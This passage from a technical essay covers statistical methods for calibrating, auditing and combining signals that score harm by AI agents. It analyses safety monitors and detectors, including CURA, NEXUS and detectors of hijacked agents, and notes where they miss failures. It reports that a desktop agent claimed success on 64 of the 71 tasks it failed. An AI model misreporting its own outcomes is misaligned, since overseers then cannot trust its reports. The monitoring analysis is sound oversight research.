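The other half produces the reliability table below, which compares predicted with actual harm at each score. Each migration has one of three scores to keep the table short.

| SWARM's p | Migrations | Harmful, according to SWARM | Harmful, after calibration | Actually harmful |
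|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 3,000 | 480 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.73 | 1,500 | 405 | 18 | 19 |
| 0.55 | 500 | 225 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,110 | 50 | 50 |

SWARM's steepness of 2 was nearly right here. The large error came from the missing offset of 3.17, which reflects how rare harm is.

The Brier score summarizes such a table in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower is better. SWARM's score has a Brier score of 0.061, and the calibrated score has one of 0.0098. The calibrated result is only slightly better than the 0.0099 from a formula that gives every migration a 1 percent chance of harm. When harm is rare, almost any forecast that gives it a low probability has a low Brier score, so operators should report this baseline alongside their own result.

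Calibration also leaves the ranking of interactions unchanged. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), Platt scaling cut the calibration error of an agent's confidence score (the average gap between predicted and actual rates) from 0.463 to 0.006. Threshold-based decisions did not improve, because each case stayed on the same side of any equivalent threshold. The database migration that exposed 300 addresses would stay in the top group, now with a harm probability of 0.5 percent.

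The check is only as good as the held-out cases. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that scores an agent's plan for risk before any tool runs. They calibrated it on 60 cases and, fearing overfitting, chose Platt scaling over isotonic regression, which had a slightly better Brier score (0.038 against 0.041). Platt scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013.

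But the low error is weak evidence about how the monitor would do on real plans. The benchmark's 428 cases are artificial and made from nine templates, so the test cases closely resemble the training cases. The test set also probably includes the 63 cases used to choose thresholds. The reported sets of 300 for training, 63 for thresholds and 128 for testing add up to 491, more than the benchmark contains, and 128 is the number left after removing the training cases.

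A mapping also goes out of date. Suppose the hosting company gains customers with messier databases and harm becomes three times as likely, while the signals otherwise behave as before. The true probability of harm in the lowest group rises from 3.2 to about 8.9 percent, but the old mapping still gives 3.2. The company therefore has to rebuild the mapping from new cases whenever the model, the tools or the users change.

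### Why most alarms about rare harm are false

Many operators want an alarm more than a probability. Take a harm that occurs in 1 of 1,300 interactions, the rate at which Anthropic's study of Claude.ai found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality. A detector has a sensitivity (recall) of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, which means that it leaves 95 percent of harmless interactions unflagged. In 1.3 million interactions it produces these counts:

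| | Interactions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 1,299,000 | 64,950 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | 65,850 |

Only 900 of the 65,850 alarms are correct, or about 1.4 percent. The detector still helps reviewers find cases, because one in every 73 alarms is a harmful interaction, compared with one in every 1,300 interactions chosen at random. But it would be a very poor basis for suspending agents. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 0.07 percent of harmless interactions.

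This problem is usually hard to see in published tests because they include far more bad cases than an operator would meet. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Where a test set mixed good and bad cases, 16 to 86 percent were bad, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2 percent of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. Those figures imply that the same detector and threshold would have a precision of about 80 percent if half the sessions were attacks.

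Precision also depends on what share of the harmless sessions look suspicious. When only that share changed, precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a fixed base rate of 8 percent, taken from the share of user queries that are malicious. Its targets are that a monitor miss at most 25 percent of unethical runs and that at least 70 percent of its alarms be correct. It concludes that no model it tested balances the two well enough for deployment. If the harm occurred 1 time in 1,300 instead, a monitor that just met both targets at the 8 percent rate would be correct in only 2 percent of its alarms.

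### Estimating how common the harm is

An operator may not need to know which interactions were harmful, only how many. If q is the share of interactions that the detector flags, the estimate is:

harm rate = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the correction given earlier for verifier rejections, in different notation. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models.

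It works badly for rare harm because almost all of q is false alarms. Suppose the detector flags 5.1 percent of interactions and has 90 percent sensitivity.

| Specificity | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| 95.1% | 0.23% |
| 95.0% | 0.12% |
| 94.9% | 0 |
| 94.8% | −0.12%, which is impossible |

A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity determines whether the estimated rate of harm is above zero. Investigators would have to check about 182,000 harmless interactions to measure specificity that precisely with 95 percent confidence. A random sample of that size would also include about 140 harmful interactions, so they could estimate the rate of harm directly by counting those.

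Weak detectors make the estimate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites work showing that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The detector here has a J of 0.85. At its median error rates in Li's study of code patches, GPT-6 Sol has a J of about 0.38, which makes the variance five times as large, other things being equal.

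In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when correcting a judge's verdicts gives a better estimate than using the same human labels as a plain random sample. For a 1-in-1,300 harm, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity would need a specificity above roughly 99.94 percent to meet their condition. The correction is more likely to help with common outcomes, but it doesn't always. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

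The 1-in-1,300 figure (0.076 percent) from Sharma and colleagues is itself a flag rate, because a model graded the conversations. Their sample was so large that chance would shift the figure by only about 0.004 percentage points. But if the model wrongly marked just 0.04 percent of the non-severe conversations as severe, more than half of the cases it marked as severe would be mistakes. The human check described earlier is too coarse to rule out such an error rate, because it showed only that most grades were within one level of a person's. A smaller model also screened the conversations first and kept only about 90 percent of the relevant ones, which pushes the figure down.

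### Known outcomes are a biased sample

Everything so far assumes that investigators choose interactions at random. In practice, operators learn outcomes mostly when a user complains, a colleague merges the work or a monitor raises an alarm. Wang and colleagues had outcomes for only a few percent of their coding interactions.

Past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) call this the selective labels problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. For example, if a court keeps a defendant in jail, it cannot see whether that person would have reoffended on release. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in medical testing, hiring, lending and content moderation.

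Suppose 10,000 interactions have the same quality score, and 100 of them did harm. The company could calibrate that score from any of these samples:

| Outcomes the company uses | Interactions | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a complaint | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Those a reviewer approved | 6,000 | 24 | 0.4% |
| A random audit | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

Complaints overstate the harm tenfold, and approved work understates it by more than half. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct either error. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that the estimate can be too high or too low even when an automated score alone decides which cases people audit. In its example, auditors check everything that scores above 0.5 and almost nothing below. The average audited outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, can then be up to 0.25 too high or too low.

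The company can still use its complaints if it investigates all 400 and also audits a random tenth of the 9,600 interactions without one. Those 960 audits should find about six of the remaining 60 harmful cases. Each of the six represents ten cases, so adding them to the 40 found among the complaints gives an estimate of 40 + 6 × 10 = 100. Chance could easily make it three or nine cases instead of six, for an estimate of 70 or 130, but the error no longer has a systematic direction. The calibration curve should be fitted with the same weights, counting each audited interaction without a complaint ten times. This works only if every kind of interaction has some chance of an audit, because weighting can't correct for a group that is never audited.

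In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 39 to 58 percent of alarms were raised on safe runs across four combinations of benchmark and monitor. False and genuine alarms often had similar scores, so a stricter threshold could not separate them. Operators also can't reliably learn to recognize false alarms from runs already known to be safe, because those are runs the monitor did not flag.

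Many operators check only the flagged cases, so they never see the ones the signal missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a different setting, an economic analysis of job postings labelled by a Qwen model. Audits of 350 postings, both flagged and unflagged, showed about 22 misses for each false positive, and the misses caused 91 percent of the bias in the later analysis. In other settings false positives may matter more, and a pilot audit of both flagged and unflagged cases can show which error matters more if it is large enough. In a test with many false positives, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses and could not show which error mattered more, while a pilot of 1,500 could.

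### How many audits are enough

A random audit that finds no harm does not rule it out. If the true rate is r, the chance that n random audits all find no harm is about e^(−rn), which drops to 5 percent when rn = 3. So after n clean audits, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier figure of 3,000 reviews for a 1-in-1,000 harm.

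To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 of 1,300 interactions, the operator needs about 3,900 audits that find no cases. If auditors find one case, the number rises to about 6,200. If auditors recognise only 60 percent of harms, the operator needs 6,500 audits even if they find no cases.

A good agent can also fail this test. One that does harm in 1 of 2,600 interactions, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,900 audits with no harm found. An agent that does harm at a tenth of the limit passes about 74 percent of the time.

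### Using a few audits to correct many automated labels

People can audit only a few interactions, so prediction-powered inference combines their labels with those of a judge model. The judge labels every interaction, people label a small random sample, and comparing the two sets of labels on that sample gives an estimate of the judge's average error.

Suppose a judge marks 30 percent of 100,000 runs as failed. People investigate another 500 random runs and find 100 failures. The judge marked 155 of those 500 as failed, 90 correctly and 65 wrongly, so it overstated the sample's failure rate by 11 percentage points. Subtracting 11 points from the original 30 percent gives a corrected estimate of 19 percent.

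*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, with a weight λ that sets how much the judge counts:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the unaudited runs) + (average of human label − λ × judge's label on the audited runs)

For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, but the choice of λ affects the margin of error. The calculation above used λ = 1, while λ = 0 ignores the judge.

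| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only (λ = 0) | 20% | ±3.5 points |
| Judge at full weight (λ = 1) | 19% | ±3.3 points |
| Best weight (λ = 0.55) | 19.5% | ±2.7 points |

With the best weight, the 500 audits are worth about 840. That is a real saving for an outcome as common as task failure.

For the 1-in-1,300 harm, the detector described above adds almost nothing. Combining it with 3,900 random audits would give about the same precision as 3,950 audits alone, because so few of its flags are true. Giving the detector full weight would make the variance about 60 times larger than ignoring it. Its flags are more useful for deciding where to audit. If investigators check 4,000 flagged and 6,000 unflagged interactions and weight each group by its share of all interactions, the variance of the estimate is about what 37,000 random audits would give.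 However, the 6,000 unflagged interactions would contain only half a harmful case on average, so the number of harms the detector misses would remain very uncertain.

The method also needs enough labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that with very few labels, the method can do worse than using the human labels alone, and its software requires at least 15. A sample of 15 audits would almost never include a rare harm.

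Finally, the audited runs must resemble the ones the operator wants to know about. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the operator reuses an old audited set in which failures were more or less common than in the current runs. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's own error rates stay the same. Li's comparison of coding agents showed that those rates can differ widely between agents, so it is safer to audit a fresh random sample of runs for each new agent.

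### What a guaranteed false-alarm rate promises

Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent completed 290 of 361 benchmark tasks and claimed success on 64 of the 71 it failed.

At each step, CURA combines six signals into a number S. They include the amount of text the agent produces, phrases such as "going in circles", and whether the screen still shows anything new. It then updates a running total:

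W = max(0, previous W + S − 0.5)

Ordinary steps lower the total towards 0, while a long series of suspicious steps raises it until it crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm. Kumar and colleagues used only successful runs to choose the threshold. They started with a very high one and lowered it in stages, as long as a statistical test confirmed that false alarms stayed within a chosen limit.

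The guarantee is that, with 95 percent confidence, the alarm will go off in at most, say, 10 percent of successful runs. To test it, the researchers split the successful runs 200 times into separate sets for fitting, choosing the threshold and checking.

| Limit on false alarms | Average false-alarm rate | Splits that exceeded the limit | Failures detected | Failures detected by counting tokens or steps |
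|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 24% | 27% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 41% | 34% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 56% | 47% |

The guarantee held well, since about 5 percent of splits should exceed the limit by chance. The last column shows the better of two simple alarms, one based on how much text the agent has produced and one on how many steps it has taken. Its figures are slightly too favorable because they come from the same runs that set the thresholds. CURA beats both at the two looser limits but not at the strictest.

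The guarantee covers only false alarms. With the false-alarm limit at 10 percent and the threshold set on all the successful runs, CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, which leaves time to intervene. Of the 312 runs without an alarm, 41 (13 percent) had failed, so the absence of an alarm is only weak reassurance.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Of CURA's 49 alarms, 61 percent were correct, but this agent failed a fifth of its tasks. If it failed only 1 percent of them, the same alarm would be correct about 6 percent of the time.

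The guarantee assumes that future successful runs resemble those used to set the threshold. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger model for planning, the false-alarm rate tripled, and they say operators must recalibrate for each such change. The limit also applies only to the average over all tasks. At the 10 percent setting, false alarms occurred in 10.8 percent of successful runs that used several applications and in none of those that used the image editor.

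CURA detects failures in which the agent appears to struggle. It caught 61 percent of failures in tasks with several applications, but none of the five in the word processor and media player, where the agent finished quickly and confidently. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan without error, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about style. The database migration was a similar mistake, so CURA would probably not have flagged it.

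An operator could use the same method for an alarm about harm, but calibration would be much harder. Kumar and colleagues could use the benchmark's automatic checks to identify successful runs. An alarm about harm needs runs known to be harmless, and passing checks doesn't establish that, since the migration passed its checks too. Confirming a false-alarm rate of no more than 10 percent requires at least 29 harmless runs, all without an alarm. For half of the alarms about a 1-in-1,300 harm to be right, at a sensitivity of 90 percent, the false-alarm rate could be no more than 0.07 percent, and confirming that would take about 4,300 harmless runs without an alarm.

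## Weighting and combining the signals

Calibration can correct the probability attached to a score, but it can't separate two interactions that have the same score. For example, under SWARM's default formula, an agent that does its job perfectly, delights its counterparty and gets a thousand tool-misuse flags scores the same as one that does its job perfectly, leaves its counterparty indifferent and gets no flags.

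When every signal is perfect, v = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1 and p is 0.88. The verifier term is the average of two numbers, one for rejections and one for misuse flags. If there are no rejections, the first number stays at 1 while the second approaches −1 as flags accumulate. The average then approaches 0, so v falls by no more than 0.2.

| Misuse flags | Verifier term | v | p |
|---|---|---|---|
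| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

An agent that worked like this all day would have a toxicity of 0.17. The lowest freeze threshold that Aiersilan and Savitt tried was 0.20, so its toxicity would never trigger a freeze. Their circuit breaker has a second trigger, a limit on accumulated violations. If the operator counted flags as violations, this limit would stop the agent, because good work doesn't reduce the count.

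SWARM's formula is compensatory, meaning a good value on one signal can offset a bad value on another. This is reasonable when a job was slow but correct, but much less so when the agent did the job well and also sent a password to a stranger.

### Four rules applied to the same interactions

The rules are easier to compare when SWARM's five observables share a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A count of zero becomes 1, one misuse flag becomes 0.5, and three reworks become 0.03. The weighted sum below uses SWARM's weights, with 0.1 each for rejections and flags. The geometric mean raises each signal to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The worst-signal rule takes the lowest value. The veto gives a score of 0 if there is a serious flag and otherwise uses the weighted sum.

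| Interaction | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Worst signal | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean job (progress 0.8, engagement 0.2) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| The same job after three harmless reruns | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| The same job, with one flag for sending a password outside the company | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nothing happens | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Database migration that exposed 300 addresses | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

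In the weighted sum, the same gain on one signal always offsets a given loss on another. The sum therefore ranks the leaked password well above the harmless reruns.

The geometric mean makes losses proportional, so halving a signal lowers the score by the same percentage whatever the other values are. As a result, ten flags would lower the clean job's score to 0.43, compared with 0.78 under the weighted sum. One flag still has little effect, though, and a single mistaken zero would reduce the whole score to zero.

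The worst-signal rule assumes the scales are comparable, which they aren't here. Three harmless reruns score far worse than a leaked password because SWARM's formula happens to reduce the rework value faster. The clean job scores 0.60 only because the counterparty was lukewarm, so the least informative signal can set the score.

Only the veto ranks the leaked password last. It depends on the flag being right and the act being serious, so it fails badly when flags are often wrong. If five in six flags are false, as with Anthropic's two-step classifier when one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a veto penalizes five harmless actions for every dangerous one. It suits flags that a person has confirmed, or acts with almost no legitimate use.

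None of the four rules marks down the database migration, because no signal recorded the missing column.

### How a geometric mean can hide a stuck agent

A geometric mean penalises one bad value when its inputs measure quality. When they measure trouble, one reassuring value can hide all the others. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, met this problem while building PoS, a system that detects when an agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. PoS computes three trouble signals from 0 to 1 over the agent's recent steps:

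- Persistence is the share of unmet requirements that stay unmet.
- Stagnation is the share of steps with no recorded progress.
- Recurrence is how often the agent returns to the same situation.

The researchers compare three ways to turn these into a health score, where 1 is healthy and 0 is stuck.

| Case | Persistence | Stagnation | Recurrence | Geometric mean | Maximum | PoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
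| No progress, but no repetition | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Going in circles while logging progress | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady progress on an unfinished requirement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The geometric mean rates both stuck agents as perfectly healthy, because multiplying by zero gives zero trouble. Taking the maximum catches them but also condemns an agent that is simply partway through a long task. PoS uses a mixed rule that gets all three right:

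health = 1 − persistence × max(stagnation, recurrence)

These are constructed extremes, but the weakness doesn't require an exact zero. With persistence at 1, stagnation at 0.8 and recurrence at 0.1, the geometric mean gives a health of 0.57 and the PoS rule gives 0.20.

The PoS rule is based on the idea that an agent is stuck if a requirement stays unmet *and* the agent is either making no progress *or* repeating itself. The rule uses multiplication for "and" and the maximum for "or". An operator could write a rule for harm in the same way. For example, a flagged data transfer might count as serious if it went ahead and either sent data outside the company or included personal details.

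### Equal weights and expert weights

Any rule that uses weights needs a source for them. The main options differ in how much labelled data they require.

| Source of weights | Labelled outcomes needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None, but the direction of each signal must be known | A useless or reversed signal counts as much as a good one |
| Expert judgement | None | The weights may add little beyond the direction |
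| Fitted to outcomes | About 15 to 20 cases per signal, and far more for rare harm | Overfitting to a small sample |
| Agreement among signals | None, but at least three signals with independent errors | Shared errors look like accuracy |

Equal weights do better than one might expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared several ways of choosing weights with the judgments of human judges. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes.

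| Prediction | Judges | Weights inferred from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

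Equal weights beat the judges every time, and they beat fitted weights in three of the four comparisons. Fitted weights did better only for the psychiatric patients, with 861 cases for 11 predictors, or 78 per predictor. The grade predictions had 90 students for ten predictors, or nine per predictor. According to Dawes, fitting becomes worthwhile at 15 to 20 cases per predictor.

The random weights had the correct sign but an arbitrary size, and they did about as well as the weights inferred from the judges. This suggests that expertise lies mostly in choosing the signals and knowing which direction of each is bad. Dawes describes doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the individual features they had recorded did.

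The exact weights matter little here because many sets of weights give nearly the same ranking. For example, if signals X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

Dawes's method needs signals with a known direction, which several agent signals lack. In Naagarajan and Streif's study, long runs were a bad sign on airline tasks and a slightly good one on retail tasks. The method also standardises each variable, dividing it by its typical spread. A flag that appears in one interaction in 1,000 would then sit 32 standard deviations from the average, and with equal weights it would outweigh all the other signals. Followed literally, Dawes's method therefore gives rare flags something close to a veto, whereas SWARM's formula gives them almost no weight.

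A correlation across all cases is also weak evidence about the few worst ones. Two formulas can rank 10,000 interactions in almost the same order and still give different ranks to the ten that destroyed data.

### Weights fitted to outcomes

Unequal weights help more when the signals vary widely in quality. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined 33 reward models and judge models to choose the best of several answers. On the task where weighting helped most, weighted combinations chosen using known correct answers had a success rate 11.2 points higher than a plain average did. The gain was smaller on other tasks, but the result is a reason not to weight every available verifier equally.

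Dawes's ratio implies that fitting weights for SWARM's five observables would take 75 to 100 labelled interactions. This might be enough for task failure. But if a harm occurs once in 1,000 interactions, a random sample of that size would probably contain no cases of it. If the ratio applied to harmful cases instead, the operator would need 75,000 to 100,000 random audits to find enough.

### Weights inferred from agreement

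Another method needs no labelled outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate how often the people compiling patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the true answers. The method can start from rough guesses, such as the majority verdict on each case. It estimates each observer's error rates against those verdicts, recomputes the verdicts with more weight on the reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

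A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges make independent errors and are equally accurate on good and bad work. If a judge's accuracy is A, call a = 2A − 1 its edge over guessing. For any two judges:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = a₁ × a₂

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent, the products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, where a judge's edge is twice its accuracy minus one. The first judge's edge is then √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so its accuracy is 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the second judge and 70 percent for the third.

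Now suppose the second and third judges are copies of one model with 70 percent accuracy, while the first is still 90 percent accurate. The copies always agree with each other and agree with the first judge 66 percent of the time. The same calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 100 percent for the copies and 66 percent for the first judge.

In practice, results vary accordingly. In teaching slides from EACL (2021), a computational linguistics conference, the method labelled 93 percent of items correctly, three percentage points more than a majority vote. On the panel of nine judge models that Kohli tested, it scored 70.7 percent on one dataset, compared with 72.0 for a majority vote, and 89.5 percent on another, compared with 88.7. Even weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised the score on the first dataset only to 72.2 percent.

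LLM judges often share training data and prompts, so *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence among them. This requires assumptions about the form of the dependence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that without such assumptions, agreement can only narrow the error rates to a range.

Another difficulty in measuring harm is that the method recovers whatever the signals have in common. If progress, rework and rejections all track task failure, it will find the failed tasks, and an accurate misuse flag will look like a poor signal because it disagrees with the others.

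### Fixed weights in a current system

Many working systems mix these approaches. DAAF, a system for repairing faulty customer-service agents, first has to decide whether a run has failed. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, compute one of its signals with weights they fixed by hand:

anomaly = 0.5 × share of tool results with errors + 0.3 × share of repeated calls + 0.2 if the final reply is empty

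They also give each kind of user feedback a failure score and a reliability, which the detector multiplies.

| User feedback | Failure score | Reliability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that it did not work | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Corrects the agent | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Reacts negatively | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Abandons the session | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Reports that it worked | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0 |

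By these figures, an abandoned session counts a fifth as much as an explicit report of failure. The anomaly signal has a reliability of 1.0, higher than any user report, but this has no effect on its own because the detector then fits a weight to each signal, using 476 runs and approximate labels that a language model helped to produce.

The detector did poorly on new tasks. Its AUC was 0.56 on 114 runs, of which 83 had failed. Its average precision was 76 percent, compared with about 73 percent for a random ranking. Yuan and colleagues still repaired 63 percent of the failures, mainly because another part of DAAF had learned which repairs work. Without that training, the system repaired only 4 percent.

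DAAF's treatment of missing signals is more convincing. Its detector has a separate term for an unavailable signal. When the researchers recorded missing signals as zero instead, the AUC fell to 0.45, worse than guessing. Replacing missing values with the signal's average worked exactly as well as the separate term. SWARM's formula doesn't distinguish missing signals from good ones, so it gives unchecked work the maximum score.

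### Weights as evidence

Probability theory offers a principled weight for each signal. Odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and Bayes' rule gives:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | harm) / P(signal | no harm)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example of a hosting company, the flag caught 80 percent of harmful migrations and wrongly marked 10 percent of harmless ones, so its ratio is 8. If 1 percent of migrations are harmful, a flag raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 8:99. This is a probability of 7.5 percent, which matches the flag's precision in the count table.

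Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. If the signals are independent among harmful interactions and among harmless ones, then:

log odds of harm = log prior odds + sum of log likelihood ratios

Each signal's weight is therefore the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The flag adds ln 8 = 2.08 when present. A check that ran and raised no flag adds ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50, which is evidence of safety. If no check ran, the flag's contribution is zero.

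SWARM's logistic curve also works in log odds, so its weights imply likelihood ratios. A first rework multiplies the odds of harm by 1.75, a first rejection by 1.27 and a first misuse flag by 1.22. Any number of misuse flags together multiplies the odds by at most 1.5, so these weights don't suit an operator who thinks repeated flags are stronger evidence of harm than that.

Estimating a likelihood ratio requires labelled examples of both harmful and harmless cases, and the harmful ones are harder to find. But investigators can collect them from complaints and incidents instead of waiting for random audits to find them, as long as those cases are typical of the harm.

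### Counting one event twice

Treating two signals as independent overstates the evidence when both record the same event. Suppose 1 percent of interactions are harmful, and a rejection and a rework each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are independent evidence, the odds of harm become 1/99 × 4 × 4 = 16/99, a probability of 13.9 percent. But a rejection often causes the rework. If every rejection leads to a rework and nothing else does, the rework adds no information, so the odds are 4/99, a probability of 3.9 percent. An operator who reviews everything above 10 percent would review the interaction only under the first calculation.

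Rework may partly overlap with rejection as a signal and still add some information. To combine the two, use the likelihood ratio of rework among interactions that already have a rejection. If agents redo the work after 90 percent of rejections in harmful interactions and 60 percent in harmless ones, that ratio is 1.5. Multiplying it by the rejection's ratio of 4 gives a combined ratio of 6, which puts the probability of harm at 5.7 percent.

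When a verifier sends work back once, SWARM's formula subtracts 0.12 for the rejection and 0.28 for the rework. Together these multiply the odds of harm by 2.2, compared with 1.27 for the rejection alone. The simplest remedy is to record a rejection and the rework it caused as one event. With enough labelled cases, an operator can instead fit all the weights jointly, which reduces the weight of signals that overlap.

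Reassuring signals can be double-counted too, and that error is more dangerous. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a case where half of the answers are wrong and each check passes every correct answer and 30 percent of wrong ones. If the checks were independent, an answer that passed five of them would have a 0.24 percent chance of being wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks of the same wrong answer, that chance rises to 4.7 percent.

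Each additional passed check is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the wrong answers that remain are the ones the checks tend to miss. If the checks always miss the same tenth of wrong answers, the chance of error stays above 9 percent no matter how many checks the answer passes. These figures come from a mathematical model, not deployed agents, but an operator can measure the correlation between misses by running a check twice on answers known to be wrong.

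### A rare harm can outweigh many small failures

The usual way to combine the probability of harm with its severity is to calculate expected loss, the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures, at $20 each | 500 | 100 |
| Deleted customer databases, at $50,000 each | 0 | 1 |
| Share of jobs without a failure | 95% | 99% |
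| Expected loss | $10,000 | $52,000 |

A score based on the share of good jobs would favour agent B, even though its expected loss is five times higher. Severity also changes which interaction deserves attention first. A 0.1 percent chance of a deleted database has an expected loss of $50, compared with $10 for a 50 percent chance of a small failure.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which most failures are benign but some are catastrophic, as common among agents. Rare catastrophes make expected loss hard to estimate from experience. If agent B deletes one database per 10,000 jobs on average, there is a 37 percent chance that a given 10,000 jobs will include no deletions. B would then appear to cost a fifth as much as A. The comparison also depends on the assumed cost of a deleted database. If that cost is less than $8,000, B really is the better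 agent.

Some harms, such as the exposure of a home address to someone dangerous, have no agreed weight. An operator can sort these into a few severity classes and set a separate limit for each. The operator still has to judge which harms are comparable, but not how many misnamed files equal one exposed address.

### One score or several

A single number lets an operator rank agents, set a threshold and reward an agent during training. Reporting several scores doesn't remove the need for weights, because whoever makes the decision still has to trade the scores off, perhaps differently each time. Dawes's evidence suggests that people do this badly. Several scores also make lucky results more likely. A new version that is only as good as the old one has a 98 percent chance of looking better on at least one of six independent measures.

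Separate scores show which measure changed, which an average can hide, and they prevent a gain on one measure from offsetting a loss on another when it shouldn't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores safety separately from consistency, robustness and predictability. One of its safety measures is the share of tasks in which the agent followed every listed constraint, such as a ban on exposing personal data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

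Much of the disagreement is about whether good work can make up for harm. It often can when the same person receives both, as when a customer accepts a short delay for a better answer. That reasoning is much harder to defend when one person benefits and another is harmed. In the database migration, a weighted sum lets the engineer's satisfaction offset the exposure of 300 customers, who never agreed to the exchange.

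Some choices can be narrowed without weights. Dawes describes a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. The parties could not agree how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each separately. For all but eight bullets, another bullet was better on one measure and at least as good on the other, so any sensible weighting would have chosen one of the eight. Using equal weights, the city found a bullet that was better than its existing one on both measures.

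Suppose a company has three versions of an agent and reports quality and serious harm separately.

| Version | Quality score | Serious harms per 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.85 | 3 |
| Y | 0.80 | 1 |
| Z | 0.78 | 4 |

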